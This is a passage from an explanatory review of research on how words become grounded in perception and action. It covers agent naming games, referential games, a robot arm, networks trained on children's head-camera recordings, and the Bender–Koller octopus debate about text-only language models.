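The other experiment used English questions about pictures. A tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" The learner doesn't understand the question, so the tutor tells it that the answer is 4. The learner then searches for a series of operations that gives this answer for the picture, such as finding all the objects, keeping the cubes and counting them. If the picture also contains four red things, the learner might wrongly conclude that the question was about those. When it later hears "How many spheres are there?", it can compare the two questions and infer a general pattern, "How many Xs are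 there?", along with the separate words "blocks" and "spheres". Scores rise and fall as in the naming game, and these changes gradually remove the wrong guesses. After about 25,000 exchanges, the learner answered almost every question correctly.

Beuls and Van Eecke built in much of what the agents needed. In the first experiment, a vision program or an existing dataset supplied the measurements, and a fixed script determined when the agents spoke, pointed and corrected one another. In the second, the learner already had concepts of colour, size and material, and could already filter and count. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua had no reliable way to count beyond three, but this learner had one before it knew any words. The experiment shows how a learner can connect English sentences to abilities that programmers have already given it.

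Vrije Universiteit Brussel says in a statement that this approach is less prone to making things up and to bias than current language models, and that it needs less data. Neither experiment made that comparison. In the first, each agent played about 200,000 games to learn about 50 words, although in the version with shapes the success rate had reached about 90 percent after a twentieth of the games. Beuls and Van Eecke are more cautious than the statement and don't claim that their agents will match large language models in the near future.

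### Neural networks that play referential games

Other researchers let neural networks develop a code with far less guidance. In a game devised by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, two networks receive the same pair of photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. One network, the sender, is also given the target's identity and selects one symbol from a fixed set. The other, the receiver, gets that symbol and the photographs in random order, then selects a photograph. Both networks are rewarded if the receiver selects the target, and training makes rewarded choices more likely.

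*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that the networks in such games usually get their descriptions of objects from a vision network, which was trained beforehand and stays fixed during the game, rather than from raw pictures. In Lazaridou's game, the vision network had learned to classify photographs by the objects in them, so the players received a lot of information about kinds of objects, such as beavers and bayonets. One might therefore expect their symbols to stand for such things.

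Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the game using 100 symbols and photographs of 463 kinds of things. They found that the players' internal codes only weakly preserved the similarities between photographs in the vision network's descriptions, which the players received as input. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in each player's code and in the descriptions, then correlated these similarities, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two players' codes correlated at 0.98 with each other, but at only 0.33 with the descriptions. Two photographs of avocados, which the vision network treated as very similar, became dissimilar in the sender's code, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical.

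Lazaridou and colleagues had also tried a version in which the players saw different photographs of the same two kinds of things, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. This should force them to communicate about beavers rather than details of a particular picture. The players' codes still correlated at only about 0.4 with the vision network's descriptions.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the descriptions with random numbers, which depict nothing. Players trained on identical photographs still picked the target 95 percent of the time, and those trained on different photographs did so 87 percent of the time; guessing would give 50 percent. For more than 99 percent of the random pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target, so the players seem to have been comparing the two items. Two people could do something similar by agreeing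 that one signal means "the brighter picture" and another "the darker picture". These signals would work well for pictures of beavers, telephones or television static without naming what the pictures show.

The symbols carried information about the input, but that information concerned some obscure numerical difference. The game rewarded the players for finding the target, and any reliable difference was enough. An observer who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the networks had words for animals. In the Talking Heads experiment, by contrast, researchers could inspect an agent's categories and see that a word meant "left".

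### Agreement among language models

Language models can also settle on shared names. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeatedly paired models from a larger population. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if their choices matched. Each model had a record of only its own recent games, but the whole population came to use the same name. Some names became the shared choice more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference for them. A minority that kept using a different name could make the rest switch.

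The winning name didn't refer to anything. The models had to match each other's choices, and nothing they could see or do depended on which name won. The naming game with A, B and C has the same limitation. Replacing "red" with "item 17" throughout would leave every score in the table unchanged, because no agent has to find anything red. To ground "coba", an agent would also need to recognize red things, and success would have to depend on finding them, as it did in the colour game.

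Grounding doesn't require much agreement among speakers. A homesigner's gesture for a ball can refer to balls even if only one relative understands it. Agreement makes a word useful to a community and lets speakers rely on experts for words like "elm", as in Putnam's example, but it doesn't enable anyone to recognize an elm.

### A robot arm that learned phrases with movements

The agents described so far did little more than point, but Harnad considers action essential to grounding. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that learned sentences together with the movements of a robot arm. The arm could grasp a block of any of five colours, move it in four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow block. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues counted these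 as eight verbs, which with five colour nouns gave 40 combinations, such as "move red left" and "put red on green". They recorded ten examples of each, with video and the arm's joint angles.

The network learned to predict what the camera would show, how the joints would move and which words described the action. It represented each sentence by ten numbers, and training tied these numbers to the part of the network that linked sight and movement. To plan an action, the network adjusted its internal state until the sentence it predicted matched the instruction, then generated the corresponding movements. It could also describe an action it had observed, though less well than expected.

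Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested whether the network could combine familiar words in new ways by leaving some combinations out of its training. They used sets of 9, 15, 30 and 40 combinations and varied the share of each set that the network was trained on. It did better on the missing combinations when the set was larger. With the two largest sets, training on 60 percent of the combinations was enough for good results, but 40 percent was too little for any set. The network's codes for sentences may explain this. The codes for moving actions were close together, as were those for stacking actions, with grasping in between. With the larger sets, this arrangement was much the same for every colour, so what the network had learned about moving red blocks could help it with green ones.

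If this result holds on a larger scale, a learner would need far less experience than the number of possible sentences suggests, which would help to explain how children understand sentences they have never heard. A language with 100 nouns, 100 verbs and 100 adverbs allows a million combinations, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect the experience needed to grow with the number of words, 300. They haven't tested this, and the evidence so far comes from 13 nouns and verbs.

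The tests were also less demanding than they may sound. A program moved the arm during the recordings, so the network didn't learn by trial and error. The network later planned actions, but the arm never carried them out. Instead, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared the plans with recordings of correct movements, and a plan involving the wrong block or action could still have a fairly low average error. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and an error of one pixel in the small video image could put the gripper several centimetres off target. Nobody talked with the robot, which the researchers regard as a major limitation because children learn language from other people.

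*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) addresses the lack of exploration in existing approaches. It notes that these approaches neglect how infants direct their own learning, and that few studies have examined how robots develop language and motor control together from limited experience.

### Robots that start with a pretrained language model

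For many newer robots, developers take a model already trained on huge amounts of text and images and train it further to control a robot. The result is called a vision-language-action model. An early example, RT-2, used what it had learned from the web to choose its movements. Such a robot has processed many sentences about red things before it picks up a red block, whereas the network trained by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues encountered the word "red" only together with a red block and a movement.

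Pretrained robots can handle far more instructions than the smaller network, but it is harder to tell from their success where their words get their meaning. The source could be text, labelled pictures, training with the arm, or all of these. With the smaller network, researchers know what each word occurred with during training, and they can remove a component and retrain the network. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues removed visual attention and visual memory, the error in the images the network predicted for new combinations rose almost fourfold.

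In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) see models that combine language with vision and action as a possible route to grounding, but argue that they do not yet understand the world as deeply as people do. They attribute this largely to the order of learning. Children build complex concepts on simpler ones, whereas these models often learn from vast amounts of data in random order. Language models trained only on text gained no unique benefit from the simple-to-complex order of caregivers' speech, but order may matter more to a robot that must learn to grasp a cup before it can learn to pour from one.

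## Neural networks trained on what children saw and heard

Researchers can train a network only on recordings of what a child saw and heard, which avoids the uncertainty about where a pretrained robot's words get their meaning. They record ordinary life at home with a camera mounted on the child's head, transcribe the speech, and train the network on the images and transcripts. The network can't touch anything or get a response from anyone.

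In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of what one child saw and heard. They wanted to know how much language a learner could acquire just by associating words with sights, without built-in assumptions about what words mean or the ability to read a speaker's intentions.

### Matching frames with utterances

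Their network is a contrastive model, which learns by distinguishing matching pairs of pictures and utterances from mismatched ones. Its vision encoder turns a video frame into a vector. Another part turns an utterance into a vector of the same length, in the simplest version by averaging its word vectors. Training adjusts the network so that vectors are similar for a frame and the utterance spoken at that moment, and dissimilar for frames and utterances from different moments.

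Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, give the formula for a batch of *N* pairs:

L(frame) = −(1/*N*) × sum over *i* of log [ exp(**v**ᵢ · **u**ᵢ / τ) / sum over *j* of exp(**v**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ / τ) ]

Here **v**ᵢ is the vector for a frame, **u**ᵢ is the vector for the utterance paired with it, and **v**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ measures how similar the frame is to any utterance in the batch. Dividing by τ, which Vong and Lake set at 0.07, exaggerates the differences between these similarities. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the network assigns to the right utterance for that frame. A second formula does the same from utterances to frames, and training lowers the average of the two.

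Suppose a batch contains three pairs, and early in training the similarities are as follows.

| Frame shows | "Throw the ball" | "Stroke the cat" | "Get in the car" | Probability of the right utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 84% |
| A cat | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 58% |
| A car | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 24% |

For the ball, dividing the similarities by 0.07 gives 4, 2 and 1, so the probability is:

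e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.17, 0.55 and 1.41, which average 0.71. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.63, and the total loss is the average of the two, 0.67. A network that guessed at random would score 1.10, and a perfect one would score close to 0.

The car frame contributes most to the loss because its vector is closer to "Stroke the cat" than to "Get in the car". If training raises the right pair's similarity to 0.28 and lowers the wrong pair's to 0.07, the probability of the right utterance rises from 24 to 91 percent.

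That adjustment also moves the vectors for "get", "in" and "the" towards the car. But "the" occurs with every kind of frame, and these pull its vector in different directions, whereas most frames that accompany "car" pull its vector towards cars. The network is therefore doing a kind of cross-situational learning without being given a list of objects to count.

### One child's recordings

The recordings come from SAYCam, a collection of head-camera video from three children. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from one of them, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The footage covers about 1 percent of the child's waking life in that period and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The vision encoder had first been trained on the same child's video, without any words.

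To test the network, they gave it a word and four pictures and checked which picture's vector was most similar to the word's. Guessing would score 25 percent. In one test, the pictures were frames from the child's own recordings, showing 22 familiar things and places such as a ball, a crib and the kitchen. In another, they were photographs of 64 kinds of objects on a white background. The table compares the network with two deliberately damaged versions and with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

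| Network | 22 concepts in the child's own frames | 64 kinds of objects in new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version was trained on the same frames and words, but the words no longer matched what the child was seeing, and it learned nothing useful. The network's success therefore depended on which words occurred with which frames.

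On the child's own frames, the child-trained network came close to CLIP, but partly because many of these frames are hard for any network to classify. A frame labelled "floor" may also show a table and a toy. The gap is clearer on the clean photographs. CLIP identified nearly all of them, while the child-trained network scored above 50 percent for only 16 of the 64 kinds of objects and above chance for another 42. Word frequency in training varied widely, with "ball" occurring 481 times but "pizza" and "crib" only three times each.

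A single word's vector could match things that look different. The frames closest to the vector for "stairs" formed two groups, one of indoor wooden stairs and one of a blue set outdoors. Vong and colleagues also mapped which parts of a frame mattered most for its match with a word. For "ball" and "car", these parts were often the object itself, but for "cat" and "paper" they were sometimes elsewhere in the frame.

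The child's family said "hand" mainly when the child was playing with sand, so the network connected both "hand" and "sand" with sand. Such a learner can't correct this kind of mistake by itself.

Vong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on hand-labelled frames and estimated that one labelled frame was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. Even so, they concluded that a learner could acquire many early words from between ten and a hundred such natural examples.

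### Three children compared

One child's home might happen to suit this kind of learning, so Vong and Lake used software to transcribe all the SAYCam recordings, about 500 hours, and trained separate networks on each of the three children's data. The automatic transcripts contained errors, but a network trained on the original videos with these transcripts still scored 56.9 percent on the 22 concepts, compared with 61.6 percent for the one trained with human transcripts.

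They also trained a network only on videos of the same child that contained none of the test frames. It scored 57.1 percent. Training on all of that child's videos provided about three and a half times as much data as in the original study, but raised the score only to 63.2 percent.

To compare the children, Vong and Lake tested each child's networks on frames from that child's home, using 41 concepts that all three children had encountered. The best networks for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the third child's network did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Language encoders that took account of surrounding words made little difference, but the tests presented only single words, so these encoders had no context to use.

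These results make it unlikely that the findings from the first child were a fluke. They don't explain why the networks remained far behind CLIP, or why adding a lot more video helped only a little.

### Separating vision from word learning

To learn "ball" from a recording, a network has to represent different balls similarly, despite clutter and changes of angle, and connect that representation with the word. Frank and colleagues separated these two tasks in their study of the BabyView recordings, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They kept pretrained vision encoders fixed and trained only the word vectors and one layer connecting words with images.

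Some of the encoders had learned from about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Others had the same design but had learned only from 9.7 million frames of the children's video. None had been trained with captions, so none had linked images to words.

Frank and colleagues then trained the networks on up to 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances and tested them on photographs of 60 common objects, again with four pictures to choose from. The network with the largest internet-trained encoder scored 81.6 percent. Networks with encoders trained on the children's video scored well above chance when they had plenty of training data, but far lower than the network with the internet-trained encoder at every amount of data.

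The internet-trained encoders still did much better when Frank and colleagues tested the encoders on BabyView frames instead of photographs. The first test might have favoured the internet-trained encoders because its photographs resembled the images they had learned from. The BabyView frames came from recordings of families speaking other languages, which the researchers had left out of the word training.

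When Frank and colleagues compared each test photograph with the average representation of each category, every encoder could sort the photographs almost perfectly. The encoders differed when the networks had to learn words from cluttered scenes. An encoder may separate a ball from a shoe on a white background but represent a ball lying half under a sofa poorly, and children learn mostly from scenes like the second.

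The number of children mattered much less than the amount of video. A network trained on data from one child or a few did about as well as one trained on the same amount from many. Letting the network choose among frames within five seconds of an utterance helped somewhat, mainly with the internet-trained encoders.

Simple association is enough to learn many common nouns from natural recordings if the model already has good vision. But these encoders could not acquire such vision from the children's video. Infants must get it some other way, and Frank and colleagues leave open whether infants learn it or partly inherit it through the evolution of the visual system. Infants also move their eyes, handle objects and see in depth, while an encoder receives separate flat frames, so the comparison doesn't show that an infant needs anything like a billion images.

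### The value of relevant utterances

Frank and colleagues also trained their best network on only the tenth of utterances that their automatic measure classed as aligned with the child's view. Its score rose from 81.6 to 88.8 percent, although it trained on about 172,000 pairs instead of 1.69 million.

When the researchers removed the aligned utterances and trained on everything else, accuracy fell sharply. Removing the same number of unaligned utterances, with similar lengths and nouns, slightly improved accuracy. Most of what these networks learned about objects therefore came from a small part of what the children heard.

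The 88.8 percent figure depends on help that an infant doesn't have. Frank and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model already trained on English, to judge which utterances described something in the frame. An infant would have to identify the useful moments before knowing the words. A parent's gaze, pointing or tone might help, and Frank and colleagues cite research in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues tended to learn words faster. They suggest building networks that learn on their own which utterances are informative.

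The networks still learned something from speech about absent things. Frank and colleagues compared the similarity of the network's vectors for pairs of nouns with adults' judgments of how closely the nouns were related. The correlation was 0.31 at best, compared with 0.45 for a program that learned only from the words of the same utterances. The visual network still helped to predict the adults' judgments after Frank and colleagues controlled for what the words alone could explain. Adding the unaligned utterances also made the visual network's word relations more like those of adults. A remark about cows in Ohio, for example, can link "cow" to other farm words even when the child can't see a cow.

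### Why children start later and speed up

Frank and colleagues compared the networks' progress with children's by converting the amount of training data into time. At the rate of speech in the recordings, the full set of 1.69 million pairs corresponds to about seven months. Children's scores came from parents' reports on 40 of the test words. The researchers assumed that a child would choose correctly for every word she knew and guess for the rest. If a parent reported that a child knew 10 of the 40 words, her expected score would be:

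10/40 + (30/40 × 1/4) = 0.44

The two curves have different shapes. The networks began to connect words with objects after relatively little data and then improved gradually. One-year-olds had already had more hours of experience than the networks but knew few of the words. Their knowledge then grew very quickly during the second year. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best network scored only 48 percent, partly because some of the words never appeared in its training data. Children again improved much more steeply than the networks.

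The researchers trained a separate network on each amount of data, so the ability to learn is the same at every point on the learning curve. Each network started with vision that was already trained and went through its data 20 times in random order. A child, however, is still developing her ability to learn while she learns words. Frank and colleagues mention improvements in memory, attention, vision, concepts, and the ability to infer what people mean. The last of these fits Baldwin's finding that only at about 18 months could infants reliably use a speaker's gaze to learn the name of a toy other than the one they were looking at.

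Some of the late start may also come from how researchers measure children's vocabulary. Parents report the words they have noticed, and most parents in Bergelson and Swingley's study did not know that their infants understood any of the test words. If toddlers become better at showing what they know, their measured vocabulary will grow faster than their actual vocabulary.

The networks also ignored word order, so they couldn't use familiar words to work out a new word's role in a sentence, as children may. Frank and colleagues can't say which of these changes matter most, but their result indicates that connecting words with sights doesn't produce the acceleration by itself.

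### A harder test

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained a contrastive network and a network that writes captions entirely on 863 hours of BabyView, without using internet images for any part. For comparison, they trained the same designs on three other kinds of data.

Each question offered two choices, so guessing would score 50 percent. The test drew nouns and adjectives, including rare ones, from the network's training vocabulary, and also covered eight grammatical constructions. To measure how well language matched vision in each dataset, Lin and colleagues compared similarity scores for the real pairs with scores for shuffled pairs. On this measure, 0 means the two sets of scores look the same, and 1 means they don't overlap.

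| Training data | Match between language and vision | Contrastive network | Caption-writing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Lin and colleagues then paired a growing share of the captioned photographs with the wrong captions. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5 percent to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6 with half, 61.2 with three quarters and 48.8 with all of them. They conclude that the match between language and vision causes the difference in performance.

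The experiment supports that conclusion for captions, but it suggests that mismatched speech isn't the only problem with children's recordings. Even when three quarters of its captions were wrong, the network learned far more than it did from BabyView. The photographs were clearer than frames from a toddler's head camera, and the captions were twice as long as the average utterance in BabyView. Poor vision could account for part of the gap, as it did in the study by Frank and colleagues.

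The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem from their scores. The network that scored 81.6 percent had internet-trained vision and was tested only on common nouns. Lin and colleagues' networks had to learn to see from the children's video and then answer questions about rare words and grammar. Neither result means that a child's experience contains too little information to learn from, since children do learn from it. Lin and colleagues suggest that future networks will need to follow gaze and pointing, connect words with actions, and keep track of things that people mention before or after they appear.

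They also tested whether learning from pictures improved the networks' knowledge of language itself. The pictures gave essentially no benefit, even on questions about what things look like, and the caption-writing networks usually got worse. Sight may help children learn language faster, but these networks didn't show that advantage.

### A thousand days of speech

Even 2,441 hours is a small sample when spread across 48 children. The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University recorded far more of each child's life, using cameras and microphones installed around the home. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), later published in *Science*, analysed recordings from eight of the project's fifteen families. The recordings came from a median of 960 days per family and included 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech near each child.

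Their networks received this speech but no pictures. The original sound contained echoes, background noise and people talking over one another, so Raviv and colleagues transcribed it and used a speech synthesizer to read the transcripts aloud. One voice imitated the child's mother and read 30 percent of the material. This preserved the words and their order but lost the speakers' natural rhythm and intonation.

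A separate network was trained for each child. One part of the network divides the sound into 20-millisecond slices and learns to sort them into 512 types. Another part learns to predict which type comes next. At first it can't predict anything, but once the network has encountered "banana" often, it can predict the end of the word from its beginning.

These networks learned from each child's days in sequence, whereas most networks learn from data in random order. They received two hours of speech a day at first and eight by the time the child was 14 months old. After each day's speech, they also trained on material from earlier days, mostly recent ones. Raviv and colleagues call this replay and compare it with the way the brain may strengthen memories during sleep.

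The network struggled to learn words when it received each day's speech only once or with just a few rounds of replay. It needed about 25 to 30 rounds in total, each as long as that day's speech. Networks also learned fewer words when trained on less speech. For a child the researchers call Coral, a network trained on a tenth of the daily speech learned none of the 649 words on a standard vocabulary checklist by 24 months. With 30 percent it learned 80, and with 70 percent it learned about nine tenths as many as with the full recordings.

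The need for replay is only weak evidence that sleep plays a role in children's learning. Neural networks usually need many passes through their data because each pass changes them only slightly. Frank and colleagues' networks also went through their data 20 times, without anything resembling sleep. An infant might retain much more from hearing a word once than a network does from a single pass.

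Across the eight families, the networks came to distinguish nearly all 39 English speech sounds and learned thousands of words. On average, a network reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the corresponding child.

That agreement is less impressive because Raviv and colleagues set several of each network's parameters using the child's own vocabulary record. They chose how often the network updated itself partly from the age when the child understood 50 words. They timed a change in its learning rate to the age when the child knew about half the checklist, and they chose the amount of replay that gave the best match. A network tuned this way should reach half the checklist at about the right age. The networks only partly matched the steepness of each child's learning. The children's scores after 16 months were also extrapolated, because the parents' reports of comprehension ended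 then.

More importantly for grounded meaning, "learning a word" meant different things for the child and the network. A parent ticked "ball" if the child understood it. Raviv and colleagues counted "ball" as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds on 15 occasions. The network could do this without any link between the sounds and balls. It had learned distributional information, namely that these sounds belong together and when they are likely to occur. A child needs to find such units before she can connect them with things, but she doesn't learn what they name just by finding them.

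For speech sounds, though, the comparison with infants is useful. In Kuhl and colleagues' study, infants learned a Mandarin contrast from live speakers but not from recordings. In Raviv and colleagues' study, networks learned the sounds of English from synthetic recordings, with no partner. The networks had vastly more speech than the infants' five hours, and it was unusually clear, but their success still shows that the sound patterns themselves contain enough information to learn from. A live partner is therefore more likely to help infants learn sounds by holding their attention than by providing information that recordings lack.

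### What matching a word to a picture shows

The contrastive networks can pick out the referents of many common nouns, as Harnad's test requires, even in photographs of objects they haven't encountered before. They do this better than the networks in Lazaridou's referential game, which succeeded almost as well when given random numbers instead of pictures. Vong and colleagues' network failed when they shuffled the pairs of images and utterances, and it did much worse when they left the vision encoder untrained, so its word for a ball depended on what balls look like.

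Their design also fits Harnad's proposal that a learner needs detectors for categories before it can attach names to them. The vision encoder in Frank and colleagues' best network learned to represent objects before the network learned any words. The network then learned each word by relating it to images, rather than having images added to a finished language program, although Searle could object that pixels are only more symbols.

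The picture test is an easier version of Harnad's, however. With four pictures to choose from, a network only needs to rate the ball higher than the other three objects, such as a shoe or a kayak. It never has to answer that no ball is present. A network that connected "ball" with everything round would do well as long as none of the other pictures showed something round, such as an orange.

A toddler also knows much more about the word "ball" than which picture goes with it. She expects a ball to roll, can fetch one, and can ask for one that is out of sight. Frank and colleagues' networks represent an utterance as the average of its word vectors, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same vector. "Where's the ball?" and "There's the ball" differ by one word, and nothing in the networks marks one as a request and the other as an answer. Vong and colleagues acknowledge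 that their model does not cover how words relate to people's beliefs and intentions.

These networks learned without action or a responsive partner, but the child in the recordings had both. He turned his head towards things, picked them up and brought them close to his face, and his parents often named what he was attending to. As Vong and colleagues point out, the network benefited from all this without doing any of it. The results so far support the conclusion that the record of a child's interactions contains enough information to connect many nouns with the appearance of things, but not that a learner can do without action or a responsive partner. A comparison with networks trained on footage from cameras fixed to the walls of the same rooms would help show how much the child's movements contribute.

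An active learner could still learn more from the same experience. Vong and colleagues' network connected "hand" with sand because the two often occurred together, and it could correct the mistake only if later recordings happened to include examples that separated them. A toddler who made the same mistake might offer her father a fistful of sand when he asked for her hand, and she would probably learn from his reaction at once that she had misunderstood the word.

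## Language models trained on text

A text-only model learns from words alone, whereas the networks trained on children's recordings also had a picture with each utterance. Its developers give it an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it predicts each word well from the words before it. It never sees or handles the things people write about, and nobody responds to it while it learns from the text. Of the five ingredients of human learning, it has only input from an existing language, which makes it the best available test of what that ingredient can do alone.

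### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the forms, and they held that no amount of it would enable a learner to work out what speakers use them to communicate.

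Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, vague praise is enough because A supplies the meaning when she reads it. But when a bear attacks A, she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and has no earlier reply to copy.

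The islander's plea for help with a bear is no longer a good test. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, released in 2019, and got nothing useful. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written so much about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes a harder task, in which the octopus has to tell which object is a coconut. Knowing which words occur near "coconut" won't help, because the octopus can't connect those words with anything either. This is Harnad's test for grounding, and more text doesn't make it any easier.

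Bender and Koller also cited research on children in reply to people who think that infants learn a language just by hearing it. The research included work on joint attention, Kuhl and colleagues' Mandarin experiment, and a report that Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German. This evidence supports their argument less than it seems to. Television has pictures as well as words, so the children who watched it weren't trying to learn from form alone. They may also have paid little attention to speech that wasn't addressed to them, a problem that a neural network doesn't have.

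Xie and Alanwar describe a formal version of the argument by Merrill and colleagues. A learner can use the assertions in a text to work out which expressions have the same value. If every expression kept its value wherever it occurred, this would be enough to imitate understanding. But "she" and "here" refer to different things on different occasions, and for languages with such expressions the task can be impossible for any computer program. This limits what a learner can be sure of achieving in every such language, but it doesn't rule out learning a great deal of English.

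### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, but never show, that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. "Postage stamp" has referents, but a stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and people who had never considered such a thing would still call it a stamp, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Because people connect stamps with payment, they knew at once that they could buy them with credit cards when the cards were introduced. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies mainly in relations like these between one concept and others.

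If the theory is right, researchers can tell what a model's words mean only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not just from its design or training data. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model the right relations because people's concepts produced the text, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never encountered one.

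Piantadosi and Hill also respond to the objection that models have no communicative intentions. In one sense, a speaker has an intention if her sentence comes from an internal representation of what it means, and they think models meet this condition to the extent that the models have conceptual roles. In another sense, she has an intention if she is trying to achieve something by speaking. They think models probably do some planning of this kind, but offer less evidence for it.

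They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the concept but has the rest, like people who talked about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

A weakness of the theory is that a set of relations can fit the world in more than one way. For example, a learner might know only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that someone turning clockwise faces north, east, south and west in that order. If the learner's "north" meant east, and the other three words were shifted by the same quarter turn, all of these statements would still be true. Adding that the sun rises in the east would rule out the shifted meanings, but only for a learner who can connect the word "sun" with the sun.

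A model may need very few connections between words and the world. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained on text recovered much of how colours relate to one another, and other research in which models needed only a few grounded examples to map what they had learned onto the world. Most of what a model needs seems to come from the relations it learns from text, and the rest from a little contact with the world. A text-only model has no such contact of its own, though some philosophers argue that it can inherit reference from the people who wrote its text.

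*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Harnad on borrowed grounding

Harnad agrees with Bender and Koller about text. In *Language Writ Large*, a conversation with GPT-4, he tells the model that its words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training data. A dictionary's words depend in the same way on the people who compiled it.

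Harnad accepts that a source can help someone ground a word even if the source's own words are ungrounded. If a girl already knows what horses and stripes are, a model's description of a zebra can ground the word "zebra" for her. The word stays ungrounded in the model, because nothing in the model connects the words of that description to anything outside language. So in his view a model lacks even the indirect grounding that people get from descriptions.

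The Turing test is meant to show whether a machine can do what people do. In his more recent text on language models, Harnad accuses them of cheating on it by using "a superhuman database of crib notes". He prefers a test for robots, in which the machine has to deal with things in the world as capably as it talks about them.

He admits he is surprised by how well the models do and suggests several explanations. One is that sentences, in such vast numbers, partly mirror the structure of what they describe. This is close to Piantadosi and Hill's view that text preserves the pattern of people's concepts, but he disagrees with them about whether a system that recovers this pattern thereby has some of the meaning.

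Harnad's argument shows that some words need a direct connection to the world, but not that the learner has to acquire those words through the senses before learning the others, as he also insists. Someone might memorize a Chinese dictionary without understanding any of it. If a friend then shows her a horse and some stripes and teaches her the Chinese words for them, the entry for "zebra" immediately becomes useful to her. It would be odd to say that her word for zebra is ungrounded because she memorized its definition first.

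### A child's words and a model's

Developers now train leading models on around 10 trillion words, according to Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*. At Warstadt and colleagues' figure of 2 to 7 million words a year, a child of 13 has heard:

13 × 2 million = 26 million words, or 13 × 7 million = 91 million words

10 trillion / 91 million ≈ 110,000, and 10 trillion / 26 million ≈ 385,000

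The model therefore gets between 110,000 and 385,000 times as many words as the child. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need about 1.4 million years to hear 10 trillion. The table gives the same calculation for two other ages. The figures for a 20-year-old come from Xie and Alanwar, and the estimate for toddlers is Michael Frank's, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

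| Human learner | Words so far | How many times as many a model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to produce sentences | 10–30 million | 330,000–1,000,000 |
| Child of 13 | 26–91 million | 110,000–385,000 |
| Adult of 20 | 30–400 million | 25,000–330,000 |

Estimates of how many words children hear vary widely. Mayer Martins and colleagues give a range of 100 million to 1 billion by the age of 13, but the upper figure is hard to believe. A child would have to hear 211,000 words a day, or about 250 a minute for 14 waking hours without a pause.

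The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because they learn chemistry, law and dozens of languages from their 10 trillion words, far more than a toddler learns. But a model trained on only as many words as a child gets doesn't do as well as the child. Frank says that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator".

In *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, Caroline Rowland attributes the gap between children and language models to children's active and social way of learning. If she is right, a model trained with pictures or a partner to interact with might need fewer words.

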